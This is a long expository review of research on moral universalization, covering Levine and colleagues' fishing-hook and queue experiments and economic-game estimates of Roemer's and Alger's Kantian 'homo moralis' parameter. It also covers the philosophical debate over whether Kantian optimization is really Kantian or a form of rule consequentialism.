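The powerful new fishing hook from the first section creates what Levine and colleagues call a threshold problem. Let U(n) be the total welfare of everyone involved when n people act. In a threshold problem, U(n) falls only within a limited range of n, called the harm threshold. In one version of the story, the hook does no harm if fewer than three of the twenty people on the lake use it, and the fish are certain to die out if more than seven do.

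Unlike most other wrongs, threshold problems isolate universalization, because the first person to use the hook harms nobody. In what Levine and colleagues call an aggregation problem, such as armed robbery, each act does about as much harm as the last, so the harm already explains why a single act is wrong.

Free-riding in the contribution game is also an aggregation problem. The two players' payoffs total 4 if both give 2, 3.5 if one gives 2 and the other gives 1, and 3 if both give 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total falls from 6 with no defectors to 5 with one and 2 with two. Someone who condemns defection in either game may be universalizing, but may just as well be objecting to the harm one defector does to the partner.

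### Counting the people who want to act

Levine and colleagues define the interested parties as the people who would act if they felt morally free to. Few people want to be dentists, so giving everyone permission to become one does no harm. *What if everybody did that?*, an earlier conference abstract by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, used a simpler definition based on what would happen if everyone in the same situation acted the same way. On that definition, the number of people on the lake who wanted the hook would not matter, because all of them are in a position to use it.

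Suppose the lake can sustain seven hooks. If three people want to use one, all three can feel free to do so. If ten people want to, the fishery would be destroyed if they all felt free to, so the model predicts that people will think it wrong for any of the ten to use the hook, even though the lake could support seven. A rule that let seven people chosen by lot use the hook would also pass the test, but someone would have to think of that rule before testing it.

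The model gives the probability that a person judges the action acceptable. If m is the number of interested parties, this probability is

1 / (1 + e^(τ·[U(0) − U(m)] + β)).

The difference U(0) − U(m) is the welfare lost when everyone feels free to act rather than bound not to. The parameter τ sets how strongly this loss affects the judgment, and β sets a general leaning toward approval or disapproval, with negative values making approval more likely.

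In the main experiment, 76% of participants accepted the use of the hook when nobody else was interested, and 44% accepted it when all nineteen others were. If the collapse of the fishery counts as a loss of 1, setting τ to 1.39 and β to −1.15 reproduces both figures. The exponent is −1.15 without a collapse, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.32), or 76%, and 0.24 with a collapse, which gives 1/(1 + 1.27), or 44%. Two parameters can always fit two such numbers, so this match is not evidence for the model, which has to be tested by comparing its other predictions with those of rival theories.

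### What the rival theories predict

Levine and colleagues compare universalization with several other ways of judging the person who uses the hook:

- An outcome-based judge considers only what one more hook would actually do.
- A pessimistic outcome-based judge does the same but assumes that everyone who wants the hook will end up using it.
- A rule-based judge considers whether an existing rule forbids the hook.
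- A norm-based judge considers how many other people think it is wrong.

The table uses the τ and β values above for the first two rivals and assumes that welfare falls evenly between three and seven hooks. As in the published formula, the number of interested parties excludes the person whose action participants are judging.

| Interested parties | Universalization | Outcome-based | Pessimistic outcome-based |
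|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| **5** | 61% | 76% | 69% |
| **19** | 44% | 76% | 76% |

The pessimist objects most when one more hook might cause the fish population to collapse. If nineteen others are already fishing this way, the population will collapse anyway, so a twentieth hook changes nothing. A rule-based judge gives the same answer in every row. A norm-based judge is harder to tell apart from someone who universalizes. If many people would like to use the hook but hold back, a norm-based judge may infer that they consider it wrong, and so approve less as their number grows. But this judge would react the same way if the lake had unlimited fish.

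### The fishing-hook experiments

Levine and colleagues first checked whether people find the argument convincing. They gave 130 participants short stories about wrongdoing and several possible explanations of why each act was wrong. For threshold problems, participants endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" 77% of the time, compared with 32% for unfairness and 20% for harm. For stories about direct harm, such as hitting someone, they endorsed it 52% of the time, and the harm itself 90% of the time. People thus accept the argument even when the harm is enough to explain why an act is wrong, so finding it convincing does not prove that it produced their judgment.

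In the next experiment, 608 participants judged whether it was acceptable for John, one of twenty vacationers on a lake, to use the new hook. John wants to use it and asks each of the others about it. In one version, none of them is interested, because they have enough fish and enjoy a leisurely pace. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided not to, out of concern for the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook and that no rule forbids it. In the first version, 76% of participants found John's use of the hook acceptable, compared with 44% in the second. The researchers found similar results with stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams.

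The two versions have the same outcomes and rules, but they might differ in a norm. Levine and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment, with 250 participants, in which all the vacationers wanted to use the hook but refrained because of a personal commitment to traditional fishing. This time, the researchers varied how many hooks the lake could sustain. When more than five hooks would wipe out the fish, 51% of participants accepted John's action, compared with 93% when no number of hooks would do any harm. The vacationers did not know about the threshold, so their restraint revealed the same norm in both cases.

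Each experiment makes up for a weakness in the other. Some of the difference between 51% and 93% may come from people who suspected that even one hook would do damage, a worry that disappears when the fish are unlimited. But this suspicion cannot explain the earlier difference between 76% and 44%, because the lake was equally fragile in both versions.

Levine and colleagues excluded about two-fifths of the people they recruited for these two experiments for failing questions about the story. The exclusions matter because someone who doubted that the others would refrain could object to John's hook on ordinary outcome-based grounds. The percentages therefore describe only people who understood and accepted rather artificial premises.

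### Whose welfare counts

A person who universalizes must also decide whose welfare to consider in the imagined world. Roemer's Kantian player considers only their own payoff. In the fishing story this choice makes no difference, because John would lose with everyone else if the fish disappeared.

Levine and colleagues separated the two with a case in which John owns a tour boat and does not depend on the fish. A new motor oil would raise both his profits and the fishermen's, but if too many people used it, the fish would die. When a separate group rated what would happen if everyone used the oil, 88% said that John would be no worse off, while only 14% said the same of the fishermen. A Kantian player in Roemer's sense who owned the boat would therefore be happy for everyone to use the oil, and would use it.

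Participants disagreed, accepting John's use of the oil 71% of the time when nobody else was interested and 42% of the time when everybody was, a drop similar to the one in the fishing story. The result also counts against a common reading of Kant, in which an action is wrong if everyone doing it would defeat its purpose, because 90% of the rating group thought John would be at least as likely to achieve the goal if everyone used the oil.

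The participants' judgments therefore depended on everyone's welfare, but the experiment does not show how they combined different people's interests. They may have added up gains and losses, or considered which rule everyone could agree to, as contractualist theories of morality propose.

### Children on a path of rocks

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg placed universalization at the last of six stages of moral development and thought people usually reached it only as adults with training in philosophy. He classified people by how they explained their judgments, whereas Levine and colleagues looked for universalization in the judgments themselves. Children may judge this way before they can explain it.

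Researchers told stories to 191 children aged 4 to 11 on Boston Common. In one story, Jimmy collects rocks and wants to take one from a path that the local children enjoy walking on. In one version, nobody else wants a rock. In the other, all the other children want one but have decided to leave the path intact. Based on responses to the first story each child heard, children were more likely to say that taking a rock was okay when nobody else wanted one.

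The effect was small. Of the 180 children who answered both kinds of story, 143 gave the same answer to both. Another 26 changed their answer in the direction universalization predicts, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

MIT News reported that children as young as four can use this kind of reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The researchers found no sign that the effect changed with age, but this does not establish the effect in four-year-olds specifically. They also did not tell the children a version in which taking rocks was harmless no matter how many people did it, so the children may have inferred a norm from the others' restraint. The second lake experiment ruled out that explanation for adults. Levine and colleagues urge caution for similar reasons.

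### When people may jump a queue

Universalization can also help people decide when to make an exception to a rule. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, collected judgments from 301 people about 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. For example, one customer wants to replace a dropped soup spoon, while another simply wants to order a sandwich. Participants also rated how cutting in would affect the cutter, various people in the line and the line as a whole, and how people would fare if everyone in the same situation cut in.

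The last of these ratings tracked people's judgments most closely. This fits the spoon case, since few customers drop one and letting them all go to the front would cause little delay. But the same people provided both the ratings and the judgments, so someone who already disapproved of a person for cutting in may have imagined a worse world. Awad and colleagues found that the order of the questions made no difference, but people could have made up their minds before answering either one.

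*Flexibility in Moral Cognition* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2022) used video clips to study the rule about waiting in line. Eight characters in a game stand in line to collect water, and one of them leaves the line and heads straight for the water. Participants found this acceptable in 28% of trials where the layout made a line necessary, as with a single well, and in 89% of trials where it did not, as with a long stream that everyone could reach at once.

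A second experiment tested whether people object to the line-leaver because others might follow. The other characters had to commit to their choices before the game began, so the line-leaver could not influence them, and the group needed the same total time in every clip. Participants still accepted leaving the line far less often at the well (20%) than at the stream (72%). In a third experiment, one group judged the line-leavers while another rated how things would go if everyone felt free to leave the line. The two groups' average answers were closely related across 13 clips (correlation 0.84).

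One result fits the model less well. Where a line was necessary, acceptance of the same character's behaviour rose from 28% when that character left alone to 72% when all eight left. The imagined world in which everyone feels free to leave is the same in both cases, so universalization alone predicts no change. People also seem to consider what others are actually doing, as Roemer's conditional Kantians do when they decide whether to cooperate.

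Participants in the fishing studies learned from the story how many hooks would be too many. In everyday life, people have to work out the consequences for themselves. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used 39 clips of the water game to test whether people can do this. They simulated what would happen if all eight characters left the line and repeatedly planned the shortest route to the water around whoever was in the way. They then compared the time everyone needed with the time they would have needed if all had stayed in line. In one layout, a narrow path leads to the only well. A single character who slips in ahead of the others makes the group slightly faster overall, but if all eight try it, they block each other. Participants judged the character's action wrong.

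Actual consequences also predicted moral judgments. Average judgments had a correlation of 0.65 with the simulated result of everyone leaving the line and 0.73 with the actual change in total welfare. A statistical model that combined universalization with several measures of actual welfare, harm and inequality reached 0.89, and fell to 0.84 without universalization. Universalization thus helps to explain the judgments beyond what actual consequences explain, but actual consequences account for most of the pattern.

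The simulation also avoids a problem with asking people what would happen. Kwon and colleagues found that, even when the layout was identical, people's ratings of the imagined world depended on how well things had gone for the one person who left the line. People appear to start from what they saw and adjust. Fully imagining eight people who each anticipate the others would be very demanding. A more recent project, *How do People Universalize?*, compares simpler methods people might use. Its simulated characters differ in how far ahead they plan and how many steps they take in reasoning about one another.

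### How many people universalize

The clearest evidence about individuals comes from a further fishing experiment by Levine and colleagues. Each of 350 participants judged six versions of John's story, in which the number of interested parties ranged from 0 to 19. For some participants, the lake could support up to four hooks without harm, and for others up to ten. Eight interested parties would therefore be too many for the first lake but not the second.

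| Pattern of answers | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| **Always acceptable** | 55% |
| **Never acceptable** | 18% |
| **Varies with the number of interested parties** | 27% |

Among the 27% whose answers varied, approval dropped mainly at the threshold of the lake they had read about. Levine and colleagues fitted their formula only to this group. They selected people whose answers changed at any point, not just at the threshold, so the location of the drop is evidence for the model. The formula fitted even better when they replaced the story's sharp thresholds with a separate group's estimates of how welfare would fall.

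The other two groups are harder to interpret. About 15% of the people who supplied those estimates thought even one hook would make things worse, which may explain most of the 18% who always condemned John. Those who always accepted the hook may have considered only its actual effects, or the absence of a rule. But some may have universalized a narrower permission, such as "anyone may use the hook if nobody else is going to", which everyone could feel free to follow without endangering the fish. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not settle which rule people extract from a single act. John's act on July 17 could be an instance of "everybody may use the hook" or of "everybody named John may use the hook".

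Comparing the groups in the earlier experiments gives similar or somewhat higher figures. Approval fell by 32 percentage points when the others became interested, so at least about a third of those participants must have been sensitive to interest. Levine and colleagues give 35% for the experiment that removed the threshold, but the percentages they report, 93% and 51%, differ by 42 points.

In the queue study with 39 clips, universalization helped predict the judgments of 64% of participants. This figure counts anyone for whom the simulated result had a statistically significant effect alongside other considerations, and many of them also responded to actual harm or total welfare. In the fishing story, the researchers had removed every other reason to object, so the queue figure does not mean that people universalize twice as often about queues as about fish.

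It is also unclear whether universalizing is a stable trait or something that most people do occasionally. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research and of work on other forms of reasoning about agreement, Le Pargneux (2025) describes the field as in its infancy and asks how much such reasoning varies between cultures. Existing studies provide little evidence on that question, because nearly all the participants in the 39-clip study had grown up in the United States and the earlier experiments with adults drew participants mainly from the same online marketplace, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Sydney Levine also co-authored all of these experiments, so replications by other groups and in other countries would be especially informative.

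## Do people universalize when their own money is at stake?

Participants in the fishing and queue studies gave up nothing when they disapproved of a character's behaviour. To test whether people also universalize when it costs them something, economists have them play games for money. Cooperation in these games doesn't by itself show that a player universalizes, because it can have several causes. A player who cooperates in a single Prisoner's Dilemma may care about the partner's payoff, may want to return the kindness she expects, may wrongly believe that the partner will match her choice, or may be asking what would happen if both cooperated. Similarly, altruists and moralists can give the same amount in the contribution game.

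### Playing against the weather

Some people might also cooperate because they don't understand the game. To check this, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre asked twenty students to choose between a circle and a square, with payoffs that depended on the temperature in Istanbul. The circle paid €10 if the city was cool and €1 if it was warm, and the square paid €15 or €6. All twenty chose the square, which paid €5 more in either case. Another 46 participants faced the same payoffs, but these depended on another person's choice of circle or square instead of the temperature. This made the problem a Prisoner's Dilemma in which choosing the circle meant cooperating, and 13 of the 46 (28%) chose it. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, since participants who misread the payoffs could have made the same mistake in the temperature version.

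When cooperators in this and related games picked their reasons from a list, the most common reason was that joint earnings would be higher, followed by having made the choice they would like everybody to make. Only a few chose altruism or fairness. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish Kantian optimization from ordinary Nash reasoning by people who care about efficiency.

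In another treatment, they assured participants that the other player was choosing the circle, and 49% then cooperated. Universalization alone does not predict this rise. With these payoffs, defecting gains a player €5 whatever the partner does, and mutual cooperation pays each player €4 more than mutual defection. A homo moralis therefore cooperates if 4κ is at least 5(1 − κ), that is, if κ is at least 5/9, whatever she expects her partner to do. Expectations don't affect the choice of a simple Kantian or a pure altruist either. The extra cooperators seem to be people who cooperate only when they trust the other player to do so, such as reciprocators or Roemer's conditional Kantians.

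### When the other player's choice is unknown

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 that more people cooperated in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiment when they did not know the other player's choice than when they knew it, whether that choice was to cooperate or defect.

No fixed degree of morality can produce this pattern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a homo moralis who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect will cooperate if κ is at least 3/7, which lies between the thresholds of 1/3 against a known defector and 1/2 against a known cooperator. Anyone who cooperates under uncertainty should therefore also cooperate in at least one of the two cases where the partner's choice is known. The same is true of altruists, because their incentive to cooperate under uncertainty is also an average of their incentives in those two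 cases.

One explanation is magical thinking, in which people may feel that cooperating could make the other player cooperate, until they learn what the other player did. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical" thinking, because people can act as if they had such influence without really believing it. Another explanation is team reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?" while the outcome is open, but only "What should I do?" once it is known. Both explanations suggest that some cooperation under uncertainty comes from how people think about an undecided situation, and that a model with a constant κ would misdescribe it. But Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's participants cooperated more once they knew the other player was cooperating, so the effect does not appear in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

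### A payoff the player does not expect

A stronger test needs a choice that universalization affects and the other motives do not. To run such a test, van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 two-player games. Six were sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. Six were trust games, and six were ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse the offer at a cost to both.

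Participants chose what to do in both roles before a random draw assigned them one. This made every game symmetric, as the homo moralis model requires. Participants also estimated how often others would take each action, and earned more if their estimates were accurate.

The trust games provide the clearest test. In one set, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or invest. If she invests, the second player can give back, so that both get R points, or keep, which leaves 10 for the first player and 90 for the second. If the first player is sure that the second will keep, she expects investing to give her 10 points instead of 30, whether R is 50 or 70. If she cares only about her own payoff, inequality or returning kindness, R should not affect her decision, because she does not expect anyone to receive it.

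R does matter to a homo moralis who would give back as the second player. She imagines the other player using her own strategy, in which case both would get R. Investing costs her 20 points when she moves first, or 10 on average because she has that role half the time, and it raises the universalized payoff from 30 to R. Leaving aside any dislike of falling behind, she invests if

κ(R − 30) ≥ 10(1 − κ).

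Investing requires a κ of at least 1/3 when R is 50, but only 1/5 when R is 70. A player with a κ of 1/4 would therefore invest only when R is 70.

In the experiment, the share of participants who invested in these games rose from 18% to 46% as R went from 50 to 70. But their average estimate of the share of second players who would give back also rose, from 19% to 31%. The increase in investment alone is therefore weak evidence of universalization, and the analysis has to account for each person's beliefs.

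### How large is κ?

In their main model, Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated κ alongside a dislike of earning less than the other player and a dislike of earning more. For each participant, they found the strengths of these motives that best explained all 18 sets of choices, given that person's stated beliefs. In their core sample of 112 people, which leaves out 24 whose estimates were extreme, the median κ was 0.10 and the mean was 0.13. Individual estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.72.

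A κ of 0.10 has only a small effect in the two example games. In the contribution game, two such players would each give 1.1 and earn about 0.1 more than in the Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they would both defect.

Van Leeuwen and Alger also grouped participants with similar motives into a few types. The table shows their estimates for two versions of this analysis.

| Number of types | Share of participants | Dislike of being behind | Dislike of being ahead | κ |
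|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| **Three** | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Every type has a positive κ, so none is purely selfish. But κ explains little of the difference between the types. In the two-type version, the smaller group chose to defect at every point in 84% of the sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, while the larger group did so in 40%. Both groups have the same κ, and they differ mainly in that only the larger group dislikes earning more than the other player.

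The estimates also depend on how people value money. The figures above assume that participants care only about average earnings, yet 83% of them avoided risk in a separate task. When van Leeuwen and Alger instead assumed that each additional point is worth less than the last, the model fitted considerably better and the estimate of κ for the whole group doubled to 0.20.

### Does κ improve predictions?

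Including κ improved the fit of the group-level models about as much as including reciprocity did, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The evidence for individuals was weaker. Van Leeuwen and Alger looked for the best combination of motives for each person, again with a penalty for complexity. That combination included κ for only 21 of the 112 participants, compared with 77 for a dislike of being ahead. But a weak motive is hard to detect with only 18 games per person.

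They also tested whether the models could predict choices not used to fit them. For each game, they estimated a person's motives from the other 17 games and then predicted the person's choice. Random guessing would be right about 21% of the time.

| Motives in the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| **Self-interest only** | 48.8% |
| **Self-interest and inequality** | 55.2% |
| **Self-interest, inequality and κ** | 55.5% |
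| **Self-interest, inequality and reciprocity** | 59.1% |
| **All of these** | 58.8% |

Adding κ raised predictive accuracy by 0.3 percentage points in one comparison and lowered it by the same amount in the other, so knowing how much a particular person universalizes added almost nothing to knowing how that person feels about inequality and reciprocity. But when the models allowed for risk aversion and sorted people into one or two types, the versions with κ predicted substantially better than the other versions.

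### Six explanations of the same choices

An earlier experiment compared universalization directly with its rivals. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) had 96 students in Zurich play one game. Mutual cooperation paid 30 each, mutual defection 10 each, and a lone defector got 50 while the cooperator got 5. As in the Tilburg study, participants made choices for both roles and stated their beliefs. As second players, 47% always defected, 38% matched the first player's choice, 9% always cooperated and 6% did the opposite of the first player.

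Miettinen and colleagues tested how well each of six theories explained the choices on its own: self-interest, altruism, inequality aversion, reciprocity, homo moralis and "conditional welfare". Under conditional welfare, how much people care about the other player depends on who is ahead. The table shows the results assuming that people who made the same choices as second players have the same preferences.

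| Theory | Participants explained | Score adjusted for permissiveness | Statistical fit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| **Altruism** | 40% | 0.02 | 323 |
| **Inequality aversion** | 53% | 0.28 | 263 |
| **Conditional welfare** | 76% | 0.26 | 208 |
| **Reciprocity** | 76% | 0.26 | 218 |
| **Homo moralis** | 70% | 0.33 | 289 |

A theory that allows almost any behaviour will explain many participants, so the adjusted score subtracts a measure of how much the theory allows. Homo moralis ranks first on this score, but its lead over inequality aversion is 0.05, equivalent to about five participants. On statistical fit, which penalizes extra parameters, homo moralis ranks fourth. When Miettinen and colleagues assumed all 96 participants had the same preferences, the best estimate of κ was zero, mainly because about 85% of them answered defection with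 defection.

Homo moralis can also explain the people who matched the first player's choice only if their moral motive was implausibly strong. Defecting on a cooperator earns 50 instead of 30, an average gain of 10 because each player has an even chance of moving second. If both players followed this strategy, one would get 50 and the other 5, an average of 27.5, which is only 2.5 less than both would get by cooperating. The moral motive therefore outweighs the gain from defecting only if κ is at least 4/5. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimate a much smaller κ, partly because their model attributes some of the cooperation to other motives.

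This game is also poorly suited to distinguishing universalization from reciprocity. Even a fully Kantian player has no reason to cooperate after a defection, because if everyone used her strategy, nobody would defect first. Of the 96 participants, 33 cooperated as first players and then matched the other player's choice as second players. A strongly moral homo moralis would do this, but we would expect the same of someone who rewards cooperation and punishes defection.

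The participants' beliefs help explain why so many cooperated as first players. People who matched the first player's choice estimated on average that 67% of others would return cooperation, while those who always defected estimated 35%. The true figure was 47%. A selfish first player would cooperate if they held the matchers' average beliefs, but defect if they held the defectors'. Miettinen and colleagues' statistical model of these beliefs puts a weight of 0.53 on how others actually behaved, 0.27 on the participant's own behaviour and 0.19 on optimism. People therefore tend to expect others to act as they do, and some apparent morality may come from this mistake. But it cannot explain why second players cooperated, since they already knew the first player's choice.

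Participants in both experiments reported their beliefs after making their choices, so some may have adjusted their estimates to justify those choices. If cooperators exaggerated how much cooperation they expected, the analysis would overstate the role of beliefs and understate that of morality.

### Doing the right thing and refusing unfair offers

Other experiments have looked for moral motives in general. Capraro and Rand (2018) varied how they described the options to participants. According to *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018), they found that both generosity and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma come partly from a preference for doing the "nice" thing, whatever the outcome. This shows that people care about more than payoffs, but a person can want to do the nice thing without asking what would happen if everyone did it.

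*Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* then tested whether moral preferences also lead people to make generous offers or refuse low ones, and found that they play no major role. This fits the homo moralis model in one respect, since universalizing can give people a reason to accept low offers. In one of van Leeuwen and Alger's ultimatum games, accepting an unequal offer gives the players 85 and 15, while refusing it leaves each with 10. A person equally likely to be in either role would average 50 if everyone accepted such offers, compared with 10 if everyone refused.

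Universalization may still matter in combination with other motives. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) use van Leeuwen and Alger's data in *Social preferences or moral concerns* to identify two types of people who refuse some positive offers but behave differently when they alone decide how to divide the money. They argue that a model with both universalization and social preferences explains several findings that earlier models did not. Because the data come from the same participants, their estimates do not independently confirm that κ is positive.

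### Behind a veil of ignorance

The largest of these experiments tests whether people universalize more when reminded that they could have been in the other position. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe recruited 453 participants in Toulouse and had them make decisions like whether to sell a defective product. In one case, the seller starts with 200 points and the buyer with 190. Selling raises the seller's total to 210 and cuts the buyer's to 100.

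Chance always assigned the roles, but the instructions did not always draw attention to this. For some decisions, participants were first told that they were the active player. For others, they chose behind a "veil of ignorance", deciding what they would do as the active player while knowing that they were equally likely to be the passive one. A selfish person would sell in both conditions to gain 10 points. Behind the veil, however, a homo moralis also considers that she would lose 90 points as the buyer if the other person made the same choice. Even if she did not care about the buyer, she would refuse to sell if κ were above 10/90, or about 0.11.

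Participants behaved less selfishly behind the veil. When the same people decided first without the veil and then behind it, the share of selfish choices fell by 15 percentage points with neutral instructions and by 19 with instructions that described a market. Because the veil decisions always came second, fatigue or practice may have contributed to these drops. A comparison between different groups, which avoids this problem, showed a similar drop of 18 points with the market wording but only about 7 points with the neutral wording, where the statistical evidence was weak.

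Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimate from these changes a κ of 0.26 with the neutral wording and 0.23 with the market wording. The estimates come from people who changed at least one decision between the two conditions, so they probably overstate κ for participants as a whole. But the calculation also assumes that nobody thought about the other role until the instructions mentioned it. If some did, the true κ is higher. κ also varied considerably between people. With the neutral wording, the best two-type model had a κ of 0.12 for about 55% of them and 0.34 for the rest.

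The market wording made people more selfish overall. In *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us* (2024, revised November 2025), Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe attribute this to weaker concern for the other person, since κ was about the same under both wordings.

The effect of the veil may not come from universalization. Thinking about being the buyer may make people more sympathetic to the buyer, and this would appear as morality in the model, which assumes that concern for others is the same in both conditions. A magical thinker would also sell less often behind the veil. Asking participants about their expectations would have helped test for this.

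Van Leeuwen and Alger's Tilburg estimates of κ may be too high for everyday situations in which people already know whether they are the buyer or the seller. Their participants always chose before knowing their role, which is the condition that made the Toulouse participants less selfish. Van Leeuwen and Alger suggest repeating the experiment with a representative sample, and finding ways to define and test Kantian morality when people's positions differ from the start.

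## Is Kantian optimization Kantian or a form of rule consequentialism?

Van Leeuwen and Alger call the motive they measured "Kantian morality", and Roemer writes that a player who looks for the best common action is applying the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle. Istrate, however, calls the connection to Kant's own ideas "quite loose" in a 2021 extended abstract and adds that Roemer recognizes this. Grillo considers the economists' approach closer to rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences. If Grillo is right, arguments for Kant's ethics don't support Kantian optimization, and it may share the problems of rule consequentialism.

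### Willing a law and ranking outcomes

Kant asks whether a person can will their maxim as a universal law, while Roemer's player asks which action they would most like everyone to take. *Universalism in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) describes Kant's principle as fixing the content of ethics without referring to desires or consent. A lying promise fails Kant's test however much the liar stands to gain. Roemer's player ranks actions by the payoff when everyone takes them, so the right action can change when the payoffs do.

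Roemer (2006) drew attention to this himself in *Kantian Allocations*. He concluded that the categorical imperative implies cooperation only if the rewards of cooperating are large enough, and suggested that philosophical Kantians might find this sobering. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and gives a lone cooperator nothing. If players can randomize, a simple Kantian always cooperates only if a lone defector gets 6 or less. When a lone defector gets 8, as in one of the earlier examples, the Kantian defects a quarter of the time. A philosophical Kantian could instead conclude that a test whose result depends on the size of the temptation is not the categorical imperative.

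Kant's test also gives a different kind of answer, because it can rule maxims out but cannot pick one as the best. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* (2022) argues that no maxim would be obligatory if these tests were the only standards for assessing maxims. In the contribution game, a world in which everyone gives 1 is easy to conceive. Kant might object to a policy of never contributing, since he thought nobody could will a world without mutual help, but his test does not single out a contribution of 2.

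Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees raised a related objection in "Kantian Kantian Optimization", part of a 2020 symposium on Roemer's book in the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*. They pointed out that Roemer's theory prescribes an action in a game, whereas the categorical imperative concerns the maxim on which a person chooses actions. In "Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier" (2020), Roemer presumed they were correct.

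Part of this gap is easy to close. A maxim covers many situations, and *Universalization and altruism* (Laslier, 2021) captures this by letting a strategy specify what a person would do in each role they might occupy. But a maxim also includes a purpose. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who does what duty requires by charging everyone a fair price, but does so because it is good for business. Kant finds no moral worth in this. If two players each give 2, one from duty and the other to impress a neighbour, their actions are the same in Roemer's theory even though Kant would say they acted on different maxims.

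Kant's texts leave room for argument about what universalizing involves. In *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, Forschler distinguishes two ideas in the *Groundwork*. The first is that if certain conditions justify my action, they must justify the same action for anyone else in those conditions. The second is the formula of universal law, which Forschler considers a quite different requirement. The first idea does not involve imagining that everyone acts at once. If a shortage of dentists justifies my becoming one, it justifies the same choice for anyone else in my position, even though we could not all become dentists. Roemer's question resembles the second idea, so his theory is at least close to something Kant wrote.

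### Roemer's case for the name

Roemer's best argument for calling the optimization Kantian concerns motivation. His cooperators act because they want to do the right thing, not out of altruism, and Kant also distinguished duty from sympathy. In the Phenomenal World interview *Exploitation, Cooperation, and Distributive Justice* (2019), the interviewer accepted that the procedure is "Kantian in spirit" before pressing Roemer on what counts as acting in the same way.

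Other parts of the theory are less Kantian. Gold (2020), in a review of *How We Cooperate*, observes that a Kantian optimizer still asks what is best for her. Roemer regards this as a strength, but it is hard to reconcile with Kant. As Bagnoli (2024) describes them, Kant's agents can act on principle even against their own interest.

Roemer's conditional Kantians, whom he considers typical, are even further from Kant. Roemer reports that Elster calls such people "quasi-moral" and reserves the word "Kantian" for those who cooperate no matter how few others do.

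In his reply to the symposium, Roemer also admits that he had been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimization is rational or moral. The other contributions included Peter Vallentyne's "Roemer on the Rationality of Cooperation" and economist Itai Sher's "Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium." Sloev and Lianos include Sher's article in the debate, which they describe as being about whether Kantian optimization can be rational or must rely on non-material motives.

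The name "Kantian" faces a difficulty whether universalizing is a matter of rationality or of morality. If it is a rational way for people who trust one another to get what they want, it is what Kant called a hypothetical imperative, which binds only those who want the result. If it is a moral requirement, Roemer needs to explain why people are morally required to rank common actions by their own payoffs.

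### Where rule consequentialism agrees and where it doesn't

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished act utilitarians, who choose whatever action produces the most total welfare in the situation at hand, from rule utilitarians, who first find the best general rule and then follow it. According to Laslier, Harsanyi's rules are constraints that a society adopts through a cooperative process, partly to avoid the burdens that unrestricted act utilitarianism would impose.

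Brad Hooker developed the best-known modern version of rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation absorbed it. He counts the burden of teaching the code among those results and gives some priority to the worst-off when weighing them.

In a symmetric game, the total payoff when everyone takes the same action is one player's payoff multiplied by the number of players. The common action that is best for one player is therefore also best in total, so Roemer's player and a rule utilitarian will both give 2 in the contribution game. They can still disagree if the rule utilitarian considers rules that treat players differently, such as letting a coin toss decide who defects in a game where a lone defector gets 8.

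The views differ in the unequal contribution game, where maximizing the total payoff leaves player 1 with a loss but neither Kantian equilibrium does. However, a consequentialist need not weight everyone's payoff equally, and the next table shows the results when player 1's payoff has more weight.

| Weight on player 1's payoff | Contributions (player 1, player 2) | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Same as |
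|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5, 5 | −2.5 | 27.5 | Largest total |
| **2** | 3, 6 | 4.5 | 18 | Multiplicative equilibrium |
| **4** | 2, 8 | 8 | 8 | Additive equilibrium |

A consequentialist with the right weights would therefore choose the same contributions as Roemer's players. But the weights have to change with the game. If a unit were worth 9 instead of 4 to player 2, the weights would be 3 for the multiplicative equilibrium and 9 for the additive one. No fixed set of weights reproduces either equilibrium in every version of this game. Someone who cares only about the worst-off player would always choose the additive outcome here, because it is efficient and gives both players the same payoff. But this person has to compare the two players' payoffs, which Roemer's players never do.

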